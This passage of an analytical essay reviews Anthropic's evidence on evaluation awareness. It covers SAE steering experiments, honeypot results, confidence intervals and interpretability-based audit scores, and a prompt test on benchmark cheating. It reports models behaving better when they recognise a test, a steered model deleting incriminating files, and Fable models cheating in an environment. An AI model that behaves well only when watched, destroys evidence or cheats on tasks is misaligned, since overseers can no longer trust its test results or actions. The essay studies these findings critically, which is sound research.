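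Anthropic knew which directions it was changing, but was less certain what they represented. One prompt pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing with one conversing with a user. Anthropic points out that steering against the resulting direction removes "testing" but also adds "conversation", even though the honeypots contain no conversation with a user. It also couldn't rule out that some directions combined evaluation awareness with something about good or bad behaviour, though it considered this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels mentioned ethics.

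One could investigate this by checking whether the directions overlap with features related to caution. The feature that grew most on the honeypots during training was "fake or suspicious content", followed by "AI refusal and cautious response language". Two features that activate on the same prompts needn't share a direction, but they could easily be mixed up.

The card gives no evidence on whether the effect went mainly through named features. The researchers didn't measure how later layers divided the change between features and error terms, and they say they don't yet understand the mechanism. The behaviour gives some reason to doubt a simple account, because all 14 directions reduced mentions of testing but only some led to misaligned actions. Removing whatever makes the model mention a test therefore isn't enough to make it misbehave. Anthropic suggests that some directions may affect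 what the model writes about tests, and others its internal recognition of them.

The experiment also does not rule out the possibility that other paths mattered. In one honeypot, the steered model went through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without any reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic suggests that the model may have entered a mode in which it took every available action without considering the ethics, or that the steering may have damaged its reasoning. The random features are evidence against the idea that any strong push has this effect, but only ten were tested. If a quarter of all SAE features caused misaligned actions, ten random ones would all look harmless about 6% of the time. A stricter control would use features that are active on the same prompts but unrelated to testing, such as the one for business emails.

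Anthropic looked for evidence that the SAE features matter without steering. On 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the activity of four features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance, even among responses that never mentioned a test. This suggests that these features play a small role in the model's normal behaviour.

The results vary with the inputs. They differed between the three tests, and Anthropic calls the effect highly dependent on the dataset. The earlier version of the model was also more sensitive to the same steering. In longer conversations led by an automated auditor, steering against several directions again increased bad behaviour, mostly by making the model go along with harmful instructions.

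This uncertainty affects the safety conclusion too. Anthropic found it reassuring that, even under the most effective steering, the model took misaligned actions on the honeypots no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time. But with 100 prompts, a rate of 8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%, so the two models could have the same rate. The steered rate also doesn't set a limit on how often the model would misbehave if it were convinced that a situation was real. That rate could be higher, because evaluation awareness outside the chosen direction could have remained active, or lower, because damaged reasoning could have caused some of the bad actions.

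The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that suppressing certain directions related to testing made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in some of the tests. Anthropic's claim that the model's good behaviour was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness" goes a little further because it relies on the directions' labels. It is still a reasonable interpretation, given the random controls and the weak correlation in normal runs.

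### What newer system cards claim

Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the findings, it mentioned testing about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, so the number of such mentions can rise even if the model's reasoning about tests changes little.

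In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. These are separate findings, since a model can represent the difference without acting on it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes its analyses of the model's internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. This is a modest and appropriate use, because evidence that a model recognises tests is a reason to trust its test results less, even if nobody can explain how the recognition affects its behaviour.

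The newest figures are interpreted more ambitiously. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

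A score of 6 is a causal claim about a single choice. Unless the investigator also changes the model's awareness and sees a different choice, the score depends on how convincing the connection looks, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Similarly, cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour.

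A simple way to estimate the size of the effect is to change the prompt instead of the activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick test in which adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The test covered a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a fall of 27 percentage points is hard to call modest, so Anthropic's June conclusion about Sonnet 5 may not apply to its newer models. Unlike a steering vector, the added line can be read in full, but the experiment doesn't show how it changed the model's choice.
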